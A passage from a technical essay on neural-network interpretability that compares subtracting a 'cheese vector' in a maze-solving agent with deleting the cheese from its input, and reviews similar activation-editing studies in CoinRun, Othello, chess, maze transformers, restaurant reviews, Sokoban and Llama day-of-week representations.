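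They offer two explanations. The network may ignore the cheese because it was always in a similar place during training, or it may need deeper layers to identify it. The first explanation can't be right for the 5 by 5 agent, because channel 55 follows the cheese soon afterwards, and the edited layer receives information only through the layers before it. The earlier layers must therefore carry the cheese's location in a form that is hard to see by eye.

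In 2024, another researcher trained linear classifiers on the activations at different layers to detect whether there was cheese in an empty 15 by 15 maze. After the first residual block, an accurate classifier needed more than 100 activations. One block later it needed more than 50, and at the layer that Mini and colleagues edited, a single activation was enough.

A single activation near the center of the grid can respond to cheese almost anywhere in a 15 by 15 maze. Each activation can respond to only part of the picture, but a maze of this size covers less than 10 of the grid's 16 cells in each direction. One activation wouldn't be enough in a 25 by 25 maze.

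### Does the cheese's effect depend on the mouse?

The same researcher ran an experiment that in effect tested the interaction term, though that was not its purpose. The cheese stayed in the bottom-left corner while the mouse moved away along the diagonal, and at each mouse position the researcher measured the average size of the cheese's effect on the activations.

In the early layers, the difference hardly varied with the mouse's position. It first clearly did so after the first residual block of the third IMPALA block, two residual blocks after the layer that Mini and colleagues edited. The dependence was strongest in the fully connected layer, where the cheese's effect peaked when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded at about four squares away diagonally.

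The cheese's effect at the edited layer stays steady in size as the mouse approaches, which is some of the best evidence about why subtraction often matches deletion. In a 15 by 15 maze, no two squares are far enough apart for the architecture to guarantee a match, so the network learned this steadiness, or at least its weights allow it. The steadiness doesn't prove a match, because the measurement recorded the size of the effect but not its direction. The cheese could change different activations by the same total amount as the mouse approached.

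Another result shows that the interaction term isn't zero. The researcher tried to predict the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese from a weighted sum of activations. At the edited layer, a weighted sum of 10,000 activations explained 98% of the variation in distance. In earlier layers, weighted sums predicted the distance poorly, however many activations they included.

If the mouse and the cheese affected the activations independently, any weighted sum of the activations would equal one number for the mouse's square plus another for the cheese's. Even the best such sum accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in distance between squares picked at random from a large square grid. The cheese's effect at the edited layer must therefore depend to some extent on the mouse's position.

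The two results are compatible, because a formula with 10,000 weights can amplify differences that are tiny compared with the cheese's total effect. Such a formula can also fit chance patterns in its data, but then it should have done well in the earlier layers too. Together, the results suggest a small interaction at this layer and a larger one soon afterwards. All these measurements come from mazes without inner walls, which the agent never saw in training, so they may not hold in ordinary mazes.

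### From location to direction

The instructions to move in the last convolutional layer include channel 121, which *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* found by comparing two mazes that differ in a single wall. In one maze the way to the cheese is up, and in the other it is to the right. The sum of the channel's activations is high when the way to the cheese is up. (These numbers belong to a different layer, so the channel 7 that also appears in this study is not the channel 7 among the eleven.)

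The study then looked at decision squares in 25 by 25 mazes where that sum was above 30. When the cheese was in the region used in training, it was up in 99.5% of cases and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, even though the cheese was up in only 39% of cases.

Setting the channel to zero confirmed that it influences the mouse's behavior. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 tiles with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese 40% of the time without the edit and 52% of the time with it. The edit helped by weakening a tendency to move in what was usually the wrong direction, and gave the mouse no new information about the cheese's location.

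No single channel is decisive here either. Zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important in the original pair of mazes changed the arrows a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. This test is weaker than it sounds, because some of the 16 channels never have activations near zero in normal runs.

These studies describe the cheese's location at one layer and directions to move at another, but they don't explain how the network gets from one to the other. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, criticizes the maze work for this, listing it among studies that find concepts in a network without analyzing the algorithm it learned. Turner and his co-workers had already said in their forum write-up that they didn't deeply understand how the later layers use any of the eleven channels. Channel 42, for example,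 tracks the cheese much as channel 55 does, but editing it seems to move the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

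## The same comparison in other networks

An earlier study of a different game quantifies how close subtraction comes to deletion, which the published maze experiments don't do. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited a trained agent so that it would stop detecting a hazard. They also ran the unedited agent with the hazard erased from its picture, which shows how an agent completely blind to the hazard would perform.

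### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

The game, CoinRun, is a side-scrolling platformer in which the agent has to dodge moving enemies and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. As in the mazes, a program generates the levels, the only reward is for reaching the goal, and the network chooses each action from a single 64 by 64 pixel image, with no memory. Hilton and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimization for around 2 billion time steps, after which it failed about one level in 200.

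To decide what to remove, the researchers estimated how much each activation in the third of the network's five convolutional layers raised or lowered its prediction of success. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to sort these estimates into a few recurring patterns. One pattern picked out buzzsaws and another enemies moving left. Each pattern is a direction across the layer's 32 channels, and the researchers removed it by changing the next convolution's weights to project that direction out of the input. Since each direction lies almost entirely in one channel, the edit nearly zeroes that channel.

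The cheese vector applies to one place in the picture. In CoinRun, the picture scrolls as the agent runs, so a fixed vector from one frame would soon be in the wrong place. The projection is applied the same way at every position, so it covers the buzzsaw wherever it appears on the screen. It also removes much less of the layer than subtracting a full cheese vector does. The most similar intervention in the maze work is zeroing channel 55, which only slightly reduced the mouse's attraction to cheese.

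The researchers ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Unedited, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

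The last row counts as a deletion because the agent could not see the buzzsaws, although they could still kill it. Deletion raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, while the buzzsaw edit raised it by only 12.39, or 39% as much. That is a mismatch of 0.61 on the scale from the maze discussion, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than leaving the network alone. Without the deletion for comparison, the edit would look like a complete success, because the edited agent died on buzzsaws about 34 times as often as the original and its other failures hardly changed.

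Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the procedure, but could not make the agent more than about 50% blind to buzzsaws without affecting its other abilities. They infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. This inference is safer than the similar one about the maze agent's eleven cheese channels, because the CoinRun network has no skip connections. Everything that reaches the later layers passes through the convolution that the researchers edited, so the remaining information about buzzsaws must have come through the directions they left in place.

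An agent approaches a buzzsaw over many frames, and detecting it in a few of them may be enough for the agent to jump in time. The edit could therefore hide the buzzsaw in most frames and still have much less effect than deletion over a whole level, so the 39% doesn't mean that the agent missed the buzzsaw in 39% of frames.

Hilton and colleagues did not report a run with invisible enemies. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies raised deaths caused by them from 0.16% to 4.69%, a large increase, but these figures don't show whether making the enemies invisible would raise deaths much further. Deaths caused by right-moving enemies also rose, though this may be less of a side effect than it looks, since enemies can turn around.

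### Erasing a disc from an Othello game

Researchers have made similar edits to networks that learned by prediction instead of reward. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model receives a list of moves and predicts the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but in new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

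Li and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether each square is empty, black or white. They chose a square and used gradient descent to change the activations until the probe predicted a different state for that square.

Unlike the cheese vector, this edit is optimized by gradient descent. On the starting square, the cheese vector is sure to produce activations that the network actually computes. Gradient descent could instead find activations that give the desired probe output but have no meaningful effect on later layers, so the result needs a check that doesn't involve the probe.

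The researchers took the network's *N* most probable moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Over 1,000 positions, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors because it was still predicting moves for the original board. The edit reduced this to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions, where legal play could never produce the altered board, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

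A year later, a much simpler edit worked equally well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by whether they are black. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate, whereas linear probes for black and white had done poorly. The probe gives a direction for each state of each square, and the edit adds the direction for the chosen state to the activations at each layer.

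| Change to one square | Errors with no edit | Errors after gradient descent | Errors after adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Optimization therefore did not improve the results here once the researchers knew which concept to look for. It is a little surprising that probe directions work so well, because vectors from linear classifiers mostly failed in two of the three vision models that Savietto and colleagues edited. A probe direction has no natural length, so someone has to choose how much of it to add. With a difference of activations, the right amount on the starting square is exactly one copy.

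Nanda and colleagues also subtracted the network's direction for "this disc has just flipped" for a disc that the latest move had turned over. Errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, which is 29% of the original number. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left less than 1%. One possible reason is that "just flipped" describes a change to the board, and the network may also store the disc's new color directly.

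None of these figures compares the edit with a changed input, and no suitable input exists for an erased disc. Each move adds one disc and discs never leave the board, so a list of *n* moves results in *n* + 4 discs, counting the four at the start. Erasing a disc from the activations leaves *n* + 3. A list with one fewer move would also give *n* + 3 discs, but it would then be the other player's turn, unless someone had to pass.

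The rules of Othello therefore stand in for the deletion. They work well for deciding which moves the network should treat as possible, since it follows them almost perfectly in ordinary games. However, they do not determine how probable it should make each legal move, so an edited network could make no errors and still give quite different probabilities from a network that had received the altered board in some other way.

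For half of the positions that Li and colleagues tested, the altered board can arise in legal play. One could find another game that leads to that board, give the network that game and compare the two sets of probabilities. The network would have a different move history, but this test would be much closer to the comparison with deletion in the mazes.

In the Othello network, information can get around an edit. The network holds a separate set of activations for each move in the list, and Li and colleagues edited only those for the latest move, so later layers could still get information about the original board from the other moves. In one example they plot, the probe showed the disc in its new color right after the edit and back in its old color one layer later. Repeating the edit at five consecutive layers worked best. In the maze network, information has no route around the edited layer.

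### Removing a piece from a chess game

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended this work to chess games between people. Two language models, with 8 and 16 layers, learned to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million online games. At least 99.6% of their moves were legal.

For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on C2. Karvonen then subtracted the "my pawn" direction of a linear probe for that square from the activations at several layers, without changing the game record. The model then produced five moves, which Karvonen checked against the board with the pawn removed.

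| Model | Legal without the piece, no edit | Legal without the piece, after the edit | Legal on the original board, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

Without the edit, most of the illegal moves were moves of the pawn that was supposed to be gone. The results in the middle column might therefore mean only that subtraction makes the model less likely to move that pawn, while the model still treats C2 as occupied.

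The last column is evidence against this. After the edit, 14.6% of the larger model's moves were illegal on the original board, but only 8.0% were illegal with the pawn gone. So at least 6.6% of all its moves would be legal only with the pawn gone, such as moving a queen to C2. For the smaller model the figure is at least 8.6%. Simply avoiding pawn moves would not explain these moves. In at least some positions, the edit made the model treat the pawn's square as empty, which is closer to the effect of deletion than a mouse simply staying away from cheese.

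In the example Karvonen shows, the edit removes the C2 pawn from the board that the probes recover, but it also makes the other pawns less distinct. This kind of damage may cause some of the remaining 8% of illegal moves.

Karvonen also adjusted the size of the edit in each position so that the probe's score for the missing piece always reached the same target value, which resembles the reset described earlier. The success rate was consistently 1 to 2 percentage points lower than with one fixed size. Searching in each position for a size that makes the moves legal gives a success rate of about 98%, but this uses the test itself to choose the edit.

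The choice of layer mattered much more. When Karvonen edited the smaller model at only one layer, these percentages of moves were legal with the piece gone:

| Layer edited | Legal moves | Difference from no edit (41.0%), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
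| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing either of the first two layers was worse than making no edit. The opposite must happen in the maze network, because subtraction is exact in the input image and at the first convolution. The results differ because the maze image shows the cheese directly, as a patch of yellow pixels that someone can remove, whereas the record of a chess game never lists a pawn on C2. The network has to infer that the pawn is there from the fact that no move has displaced or captured it. The early layers have not yet computed the board state, so a "pawn on C2" vector has little to remove there.

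Editing at the last layer has almost no effect, presumably because the model has mostly settled on a move by then. The last convolution of the maze network has the same problem.

One could test the chess edit against a real deletion by writing a game in which the pawn gets captured and the rest of the position comes out the same. But such a game would probably contain some very odd moves, and the models respond to more than the final position. Karvonen found that they also estimate the players' skill. When games began with 20 random moves, a probe classified 99.4% of them as games between weak players, and the larger model's win rate against a chess program fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The written game might therefore remove the pawn and also make the model play worse, so a mismatch between the deletion and the subtraction could come from the odd moves rather than from the subtraction.

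Karvonen's experiments with playing strength are one of the few direct comparisons between a trained probe and a simple difference of activations, and neither method was clearly better. The difference vector was the average activation over 2,000 games between strong players minus the average over 2,000 between weak ones. Adding it after the random openings raised the larger model's win rate to 43.2%, compared with 42.2% for the best probe vector. In the smaller model, the rates were 31.3% and 24.7%. Probe vectors appear to have been better at weakening the models, although Karvonen writes that difference vectors won every such test. On normal boards, the probe vectors lowered the win rates to 7.9% and 3.8%, and the difference vectors only to 11.9% and 5.5%.

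The results so far can go on a common scale if one divides the gap that remains after an edit by the gap before it:

| Edit | Standard of comparison | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, buzzsaw direction removed | failures with invisible buzzsaws | 61% |
| Othello, disc erased by adding a vector | legal moves | 1% |
| Othello, disc flipped by adding a vector | legal moves | 4% |
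| Chess, piece subtracted, 16 layers | legal moves | 13% |
| Chess, piece subtracted, 8 layers | legal moves | 16% |

The CoinRun edit removed one direction at one layer, while the chess and Othello edits acted at several layers. The standards for success also differ, since an edited chess model passes by making any legal move, but the CoinRun agent had to fail as often as an agent that couldn't see buzzsaws. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that edits work better in board games than in video games. CoinRun is the only row that uses deletion in the same sense as the maze experiments, and it has by far the largest gap.

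### Opening and closing corridors in a written maze

In the maze agent, subtracting the cheese vector worked but adding it mostly didn't, while the reverse was true of the vector for the top-right corridor. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards et al., 2024) also found that adding features works better than removing them, in transformers trained to solve mazes.

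Their networks are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and they receive each maze as text. The text lists every pair of neighboring squares with an open connection, separated by semicolons, and then gives the start and the target. They learned by predicting the correct path one square at a time, without any reward. The researchers studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which differ mainly in how they encode an item's position in the list. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry solves 94.3%.

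To find the connections inside the networks, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Terry, one feature corresponds almost perfectly to each connection. The researchers opened a connection by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed, and closed one by setting its feature to zero. They counted an edit as a success if the network then gave the correct path for the altered maze. This test is close to a comparison with a real edit of the input, but the expected path was determined from the altered maze, not by running the network on it.

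Adding connections worked in 35% of cases in Stan, and removing them never worked. To test removal, the researchers started from mazes with an extra connection in their descriptions. Stan can't handle descriptions longer than those in its training, so it failed on these mazes even before the edit. Its failure therefore has little to do with removing connections. Only the results from Terry support Spies and colleagues' finding that adding connections is easier than removing them.

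They suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. This fits the results for the top-right vector but not those for the cheese vector. In the maze agent, the edits that worked were the ones that moved the activations from those of one real picture toward those of another. That can't explain the results for Terry, because opening a closed connection and closing an open one both lead to the activations of a possible maze.

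Another possible explanation is that the network recovers a removed connection from the text. The researchers changed the activations at the semicolons, but the names of the two connected squares are still in the text, and later layers could use them to find the connection again. No text contradicts a connection that the researchers add. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would produce the asymmetry even if the network doesn't inherently treat presence and absence differently. The unusual starting mazes may also have made removal harder for Terry.

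Stan's 35% is also interesting because adding the same connection to the written description would make it too long, and Stan would fail. Editing the activations therefore gives more sensible behavior than changing the input, so a mismatch between the two would suggest a problem with the changed input rather than the edit. Deleting the cheese may cause a milder form of the same problem, because the maze agent never trained on a maze without cheese.

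### Taking the food out of a restaurant review

It's less obvious what deleting something from a text would mean. One can erase a piece of cheese by painting over a few pixels, but praise for a restaurant's food may run through several sentences. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 OpenTable reviews. Each new version changed only what the review said about the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise, or left that topic out. The resulting dataset contains 15,089 texts.

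In the simplest example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent decor, but rude waiter". Real reviews needed more work, and many rewritten versions differ substantially from the originals. Five other people rated each text, and in 99% of cases a majority agreed that the edit had changed the topic as intended. Rewriting is therefore a reasonable way to delete a topic, but it is noisier than painting over the cheese, because a writer who removes mentions of food may also change the tone of the rest.

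The researchers then took BERT, a language model that other researchers had already trained on general text, and trained it further to predict a review's rating from one to five stars. They used 1,755 reviews for this and kept all the versions of a test review out of the training set. On average, deleting praise for the food lowered the predicted rating by 0.82 stars, and deleting a complaint about the food raised it by 1.00. (Human readers changed their ratings by more, 1.02 and 1.37 stars, but an edit to the network should match the network's own response to the rewritten text.)

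The benchmark measures how well a method predicts the effect of each rewrite. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output for the original review, $f(x')$ its output for the rewritten one, and $\tilde f(x)$ the output after a method has removed the concept from the activations for the original. The error is the distance between the real effect and the predicted effect. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the original output cancels:

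$$\big\|\,[f(x')-f(x)]-[\tilde f(x)-f(x)]\,\big\|=\big\|f(x')-\tilde f(x)\big\|$$

So this version of the error is the difference between the output after deletion and the output after removal inside the network. A test for a match in the mazes should measure the same difference. Abraham and colleagues also used two partial measures, one comparing only the direction of the effects and the other only their size.

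Of the six established methods tested, two remove a concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept in the activations, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what is left. CausaLM trains a new language model with an extra objective that penalizes information about the concept, so it isn't really an edit to the original network.

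Neither INLP nor CausaLM did well overall. The best method on the complete measure was a simple baseline that doesn't change the activations at all. To predict the effect of removing food from a review, it finds another real review that doesn't mention food but makes similar judgments about the other topics, and uses the classifier's output for that review. INLP tied with this baseline on direction but not on the measures that include size. CausaLM did not come first on any of the three measures.

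INLP therefore tends to move the rating in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Similarly, a mouse can ignore the cheese without acting as it would if the cheese were deleted. The result also fits the difference between erasure and deletion in the two-number example, where making the cheese undetectable left the network in a state halfway between cheese and no cheese.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the removal methods. The baseline receives a label for the change the writer is supposed to make and predicted labels for the other topics, while INLP gets neither. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP might win if it were extended to use this information. They also think that working directly on the original model helps, since both INLP and the baseline do so and CausaLM doesn't. They did not test the cheese vector's method, which subtracts the difference in activations between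 two texts. That test would be trivial if the vector came from the review's own rewritten version at the same layer, but it would be fair with a vector from other reviews.

### Agents that have a plan or a preference

More recent attempts to steer reinforcement-learning agents mostly aim to change where the agent plans to go, not which objects it detects. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained it by reinforcement learning for 250 million steps on 8-by-8 boards. Unlike the maze agent, it has a memory, which it updates three times before each move.

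Linear probes could predict from the memory whether the agent would later step onto a given square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square and which way. Bush and colleagues used the probes' vectors to change these plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" at each square of the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction leading into it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

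| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly do more than disturb the network. Still, random vectors of similar size sent the agent along the desired path about 30% of the time, though this rate varied widely between sets. When an agent has only two sensible routes, pushing it off one can be enough to make it take the other. Comparing the probe vectors only with an unedited agent would have overstated their specific effect, because random vectors can achieve some of the same successes.

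The edit goes directly into the agent's memory, but the agent keeps receiving pictures of the open short route, so Bush and colleagues added the "never" vectors again at every step. Edits to the maze agent also have to be repeated, but that is because its network has no memory, so each edit lasts only one step.

These experiments do not include a deletion baseline. The closest equivalent would be to put a wall across the short route and compare the agent's moves with those after the edit. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, so such inputs are available. But their main test of the vectors only measures whether the agent takes the long route, so an agent that hesitated first or had a different plan for the boxes would still pass.

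In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show that a difference of activations can fail completely when there is no object to take the difference over. They trained a small network to cross a grid by either an upper or a lower route. To try to make it prefer the upper route, they collected runs along each, averaged the activations for each set and added the difference. The probability of taking the upper route was 0.43 before the edit and 0.41 after.

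The reason is simple. At the fork, a run that is about to go up and a run that is about to go down receive the same observation. The network has no memory, so its activations $h$ are also the same, and their difference is

$$h-h=0$$

The activations differ only on later squares, after the agent has chosen, so averaging over whole runs gives a vector that reflects where the agent has gone rather than what made it go there.

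The cheese vector avoids this because it compares two pictures with the mouse on the same square. Suppose someone had instead taken runs in which the mouse went to the cheese and subtracted runs in the same maze in which it went to the corner. The pictures would be identical in both sets of runs up to and including the decision square, so the vector would come only from squares the mouse reached after it had chosen.

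Poupart and colleagues get around the problem by using the actions that the agent took. Their vector is

$$v=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,(G-b)\,g\big], \qquad g=\nabla_h\log\pi(a\mid o)$$

The average is over all steps of the recorded runs. The gradient $g$ is the change in the activations that would most increase the probability of the action $a$, given the observation $o$. $G$ is the reward that the run later earned for taking the preferred route, and $b$ is a reference value for that observation. An action counts positively if $G$ is greater than $b$ and negatively if it is less. The factor $\rho$ corrects for runs that came from a different policy, and equals 1 otherwise. The gradients for "up" and "down" differ even if the activations at the fork are identical.

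Adding this vector raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82, close to the 0.86 from retraining the network's weights. The vector is optimized, like the gradient descent edit in Othello, but here the optimization does something that a difference of activations can't.

They also tried COAST, a method that another group introduced in 2026 for steering robots whose networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. COAST uses activations from successful and failed runs to find which directions to keep and which to suppress. In the grid, where runs along the upper route replaced the successful runs, it reached only 0.49. The network was tiny and had no memory, so this result is weak evidence about how well COAST works in a robot.

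In the grid, Poupart and colleagues compare their vector with other steering methods, random vectors and retraining, but not with a grid whose lower route is blocked. They could make that comparison, but the goal would not be for the two to match. A competent agent would always go up if the lower route were blocked, while the steered agent still goes down about one time in five. That is reasonable for an agent that prefers the upper route but can still see both.

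## What a match shows about the representation, and what it does not

Suppose subtraction and deletion gave the same action probabilities on every square of every maze. Nobody has published a result that good, and it would still leave room to disagree about what the cheese vector is. One could draw at least five conclusions, each needing more evidence than the one before:

1. Subtracting the vector controls the mouse's behavior in these mazes.
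2. The later layers use information about the cheese that is present at the edited layer.
3. The cheese's effect on that layer nearly adds to the mouse's.
4. The vector is the network's concept of cheese.
5. The edit removes a goal and not a perception.

### How much control

Claiming control requires showing that the edit changed the mouse's behavior and that it didn't do so by damaging the network in general. The experiment on 100 mazes shows the change, and the comparison with random numbers makes general damage unlikely. Neither test involves deletion, so the claim would hold even if subtraction and deletion rarely matched.

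"Control" is too strong a word for what the experiments show. Adding the vector doesn't make the 5 by 5 agent seek cheese more, and the vector from seed 0 has no effect in seed 3. Sending the mouse to a chosen place is also unreliable. One off-the-cuff estimate, given in reply to a reader's question under the forum write-up by Mini and colleagues, is that changing about 11 activations gets the mouse to the top-left corner of the largest mazes 50% of the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time.

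If subtraction matches deletion, you can predict where the mouse will go after the subtraction by running the unedited network on a picture without the cheese. Knowing only that subtraction works, you can say just where the mouse probably won't go.

### Why the same actions can hide different activations

A maze without loops gives the mouse few real choices. In a corridor, any network that can still navigate will mostly keep the mouse moving forward. The decision square has two sensible routes, so two networks that favor the same route match on only one binary choice. A network that can't detect the cheese would send the mouse toward the corner, but so would one that detects the cheese and favors the corner more strongly.

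Suppose two activations determine a mouse's choice at a fork. The first represents the cheese, the second represents the attraction of the corner, and the score for turning toward the cheese is the first minus the second. With cheese present, the activations are (1, 0) and the score is 1. Deleting the cheese gives (0, 0) and a score of 0. Leaving the cheese in place but raising the second activation to 1 gives (1, 1) and also a score of 0. The mouse acts the same way in both cases, but in the second the network still represents the cheese.

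Comparing exact probabilities on every square is a stricter test, but it still leaves most of the network's internal state undetermined. If the corridors of a 25 by 25 maze join cells on every other tile, the maze has 13 × 13 = 169 cells and 168 openings between them, or 337 free squares. Each square has four independent action probabilities, so a perfect match fixes 1,348 numbers, while the edited layer has 32,768 activations. For small changes, keeping one probability fixed rules out at most one independent direction. That leaves at least 31,420 independent directions in which shifting the activations on every square would not change any action probability in the maze, to a first approximation.

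Agreement is stronger evidence where the mouse behaves oddly. Most competent networks would send the mouse down the same corridor, but few would make it stop at the same arbitrary place short of the corner. The nearly blank difference plot for seed 0 is useful partly because it covers the whole maze, including the place where the cheese-free mouse settles.

### Cheese information at the edited layer

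Deleting the cheese from the picture is enough to show that later layers use cheese information from the edited layer, without the subtraction experiment. In many mazes, the deletion changes the action probabilities. The later layers receive only the edited layer's activations, so the effect of the deletion must pass through them.

The argument wouldn't carry over to the Othello network, where information can get around an edit.

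A successful edit is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because an edit can change cheese-seeking without changing any representation of cheese. In the two-activation example, raising the second activation stops the mouse from seeking cheese, even though that activation carries no information about the cheese.

It is harder to establish which activations the later layers use, and for what. The resampling tests support a role for the eleven channels that track the cheese, but a channel can track the cheese without influencing the mouse. In an appendix, Mini and colleagues list seven of the eleven as "effective" for retargeting, leaving out channels 7, 42, 44 and 99.

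Using integrated gradients, Ulisse Mini also found some evidence that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. This method estimates how much an activation contributes to an output by adding up the output's sensitivity to that activation as the input changes gradually from a reference value. An observer can therefore get the same information about the cheese from two channels that the network uses differently.

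### Additive, but not a single direction

The cheese's effect is additive if it is the same wherever the mouse stands, meaning the interaction term is zero. People who work with steering vectors often assume that a concept has one direction in the activations, but either property can hold without the other.

| | Effect doesn't depend on the mouse | Effect depends on the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction for every cheese position | One vector works everywhere | The direction is right, but the amount to subtract varies |
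| Different direction for each cheese position | Each cheese position needs its own vector | Each pair of positions needs its own vector |

The maze agent seems closest to the bottom-left entry. Its vector works as the mouse moves through much of a maze, but stops working if the cheese is more than about two tiles from its original position.

We can see why with invented numbers for one row of a channel. Suppose cheese raises the activation at its own cell by 1 and at the cells on either side by 0.4, so its effect is (0.4, 1, 0.4, 0, 0). Moving the cheese one cell to the right gives (0, 0.4, 1, 0.4, 0). The cosine similarity between these lists is 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. After a move of two cells it is 0.12, and after three it is 0. Two tiles in the maze are 1.3 cells at the edited layer, so a real pattern about this narrow would produce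 roughly the limit that Mini and colleagues observed.

Turner's forecasts show how much this matters outside the maze. He first gave a 70% chance that such vectors would perform at least as well as the earlier edit that made the CoinRun agent partly blind to buzzsaws. He lowered this to 40% when he realized that buzzsaws move around the picture, then raised it to 60% after further results.

A match between subtraction and deletion is only indirect evidence of additivity, because the later layers may barely respond to an interaction term. One can measure additivity directly by dividing the size of the interaction term by the size of the cheese vector:

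$$r(p)=\frac{\lVert D(p)-D(p_0)\rVert}{\lVert D(p_0)\rVert}$$

$r$ is 0 if the cheese has the same effect at $p$ as at the start. It also detects changes in direction, which measuring size alone would miss. For example, if the effect is (1, 0) at the start and (0, 1) near the cheese, its size hasn't changed, but $r$ is 1.41.

The effect's size stays steady, while a weighted sum of activations can still recover the distance to the cheese. This evidence is consistent with a small $r$ over most of the maze, but it doesn't measure $r$. Calling the effect "nearly additive" is reasonable for now, though this is the first of the five claims that needs another experiment.

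### Curved representations

If a concept takes many values, the activations for those values may lie along a curve. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, published in 2026 by a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, gives the days of the week as an example. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or the equivalent in more dimensions.)

The researchers asked the language model Llama-3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. The activations formed a cluster for each of the seven answers, and the clusters were arranged roughly in a circle. The model's output probabilities formed the same pattern, because when the model answers "Monday" it also gives Sunday and Tuesday a higher probability than Thursday.

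The researchers then moved the activations from Monday to Friday. Moving them along the circle shifted the model's answer through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, but moving them in a straight line produced answers that weren't days of the week. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of that line is less than a quarter of the radius from the center, where none of the ordinary questions would put the activations.

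They also worked in the opposite direction. They searched, without using the fitted circle, for changes to the activations that would make the outputs move smoothly from day to day. The resulting path through the activations had a similar shape, which makes it less likely that the circle is just a convenient way to draw the data.

The activations for different cheese locations probably form a curved surface too. Halfway along a straight line from the activations for "cheese on the left" to those for "cheese on the right", channel 55 would have a value of 0.2 at both locations, the average of its usual values with and without cheese. The result would be two weak patches, whereas a real piece of cheese halfway between the two locations would produce one strong patch in the middle. Retargeting the mouse by moving the channel's positive value to another cell is a crude way to follow this surface.

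But curvature is less of a problem for subtracting the cheese vector than it might seem. On the starting square, the subtraction moves in a straight line between two ordinary states of the network, so it reaches the same endpoint as a curved path would. Away from that square, the mismatch arises because the mouse has moved, and knowing the shape of the surface of cheese locations wouldn't by itself remove it.

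Goodfire found similar structure for months, letters and ages, in an artificial task with a known geometry, and in a model that predicts a car's position on a hill. Most of these are ordered quantities with many values between the extremes. Cheese is either present in a picture or absent, so there may be no natural path between the two. Fitting a curve also requires examples along its length, while the cheese vector requires only two pictures.

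### Is the vector a concept?

If the cheese vector were the network's concept of cheese, it should apply wherever the cheese is, but it doesn't. The concept could instead be a pattern across the 128 channels, which the network copies to wherever it finds cheese. This is plausible because convolutions use the same weights across the whole image.

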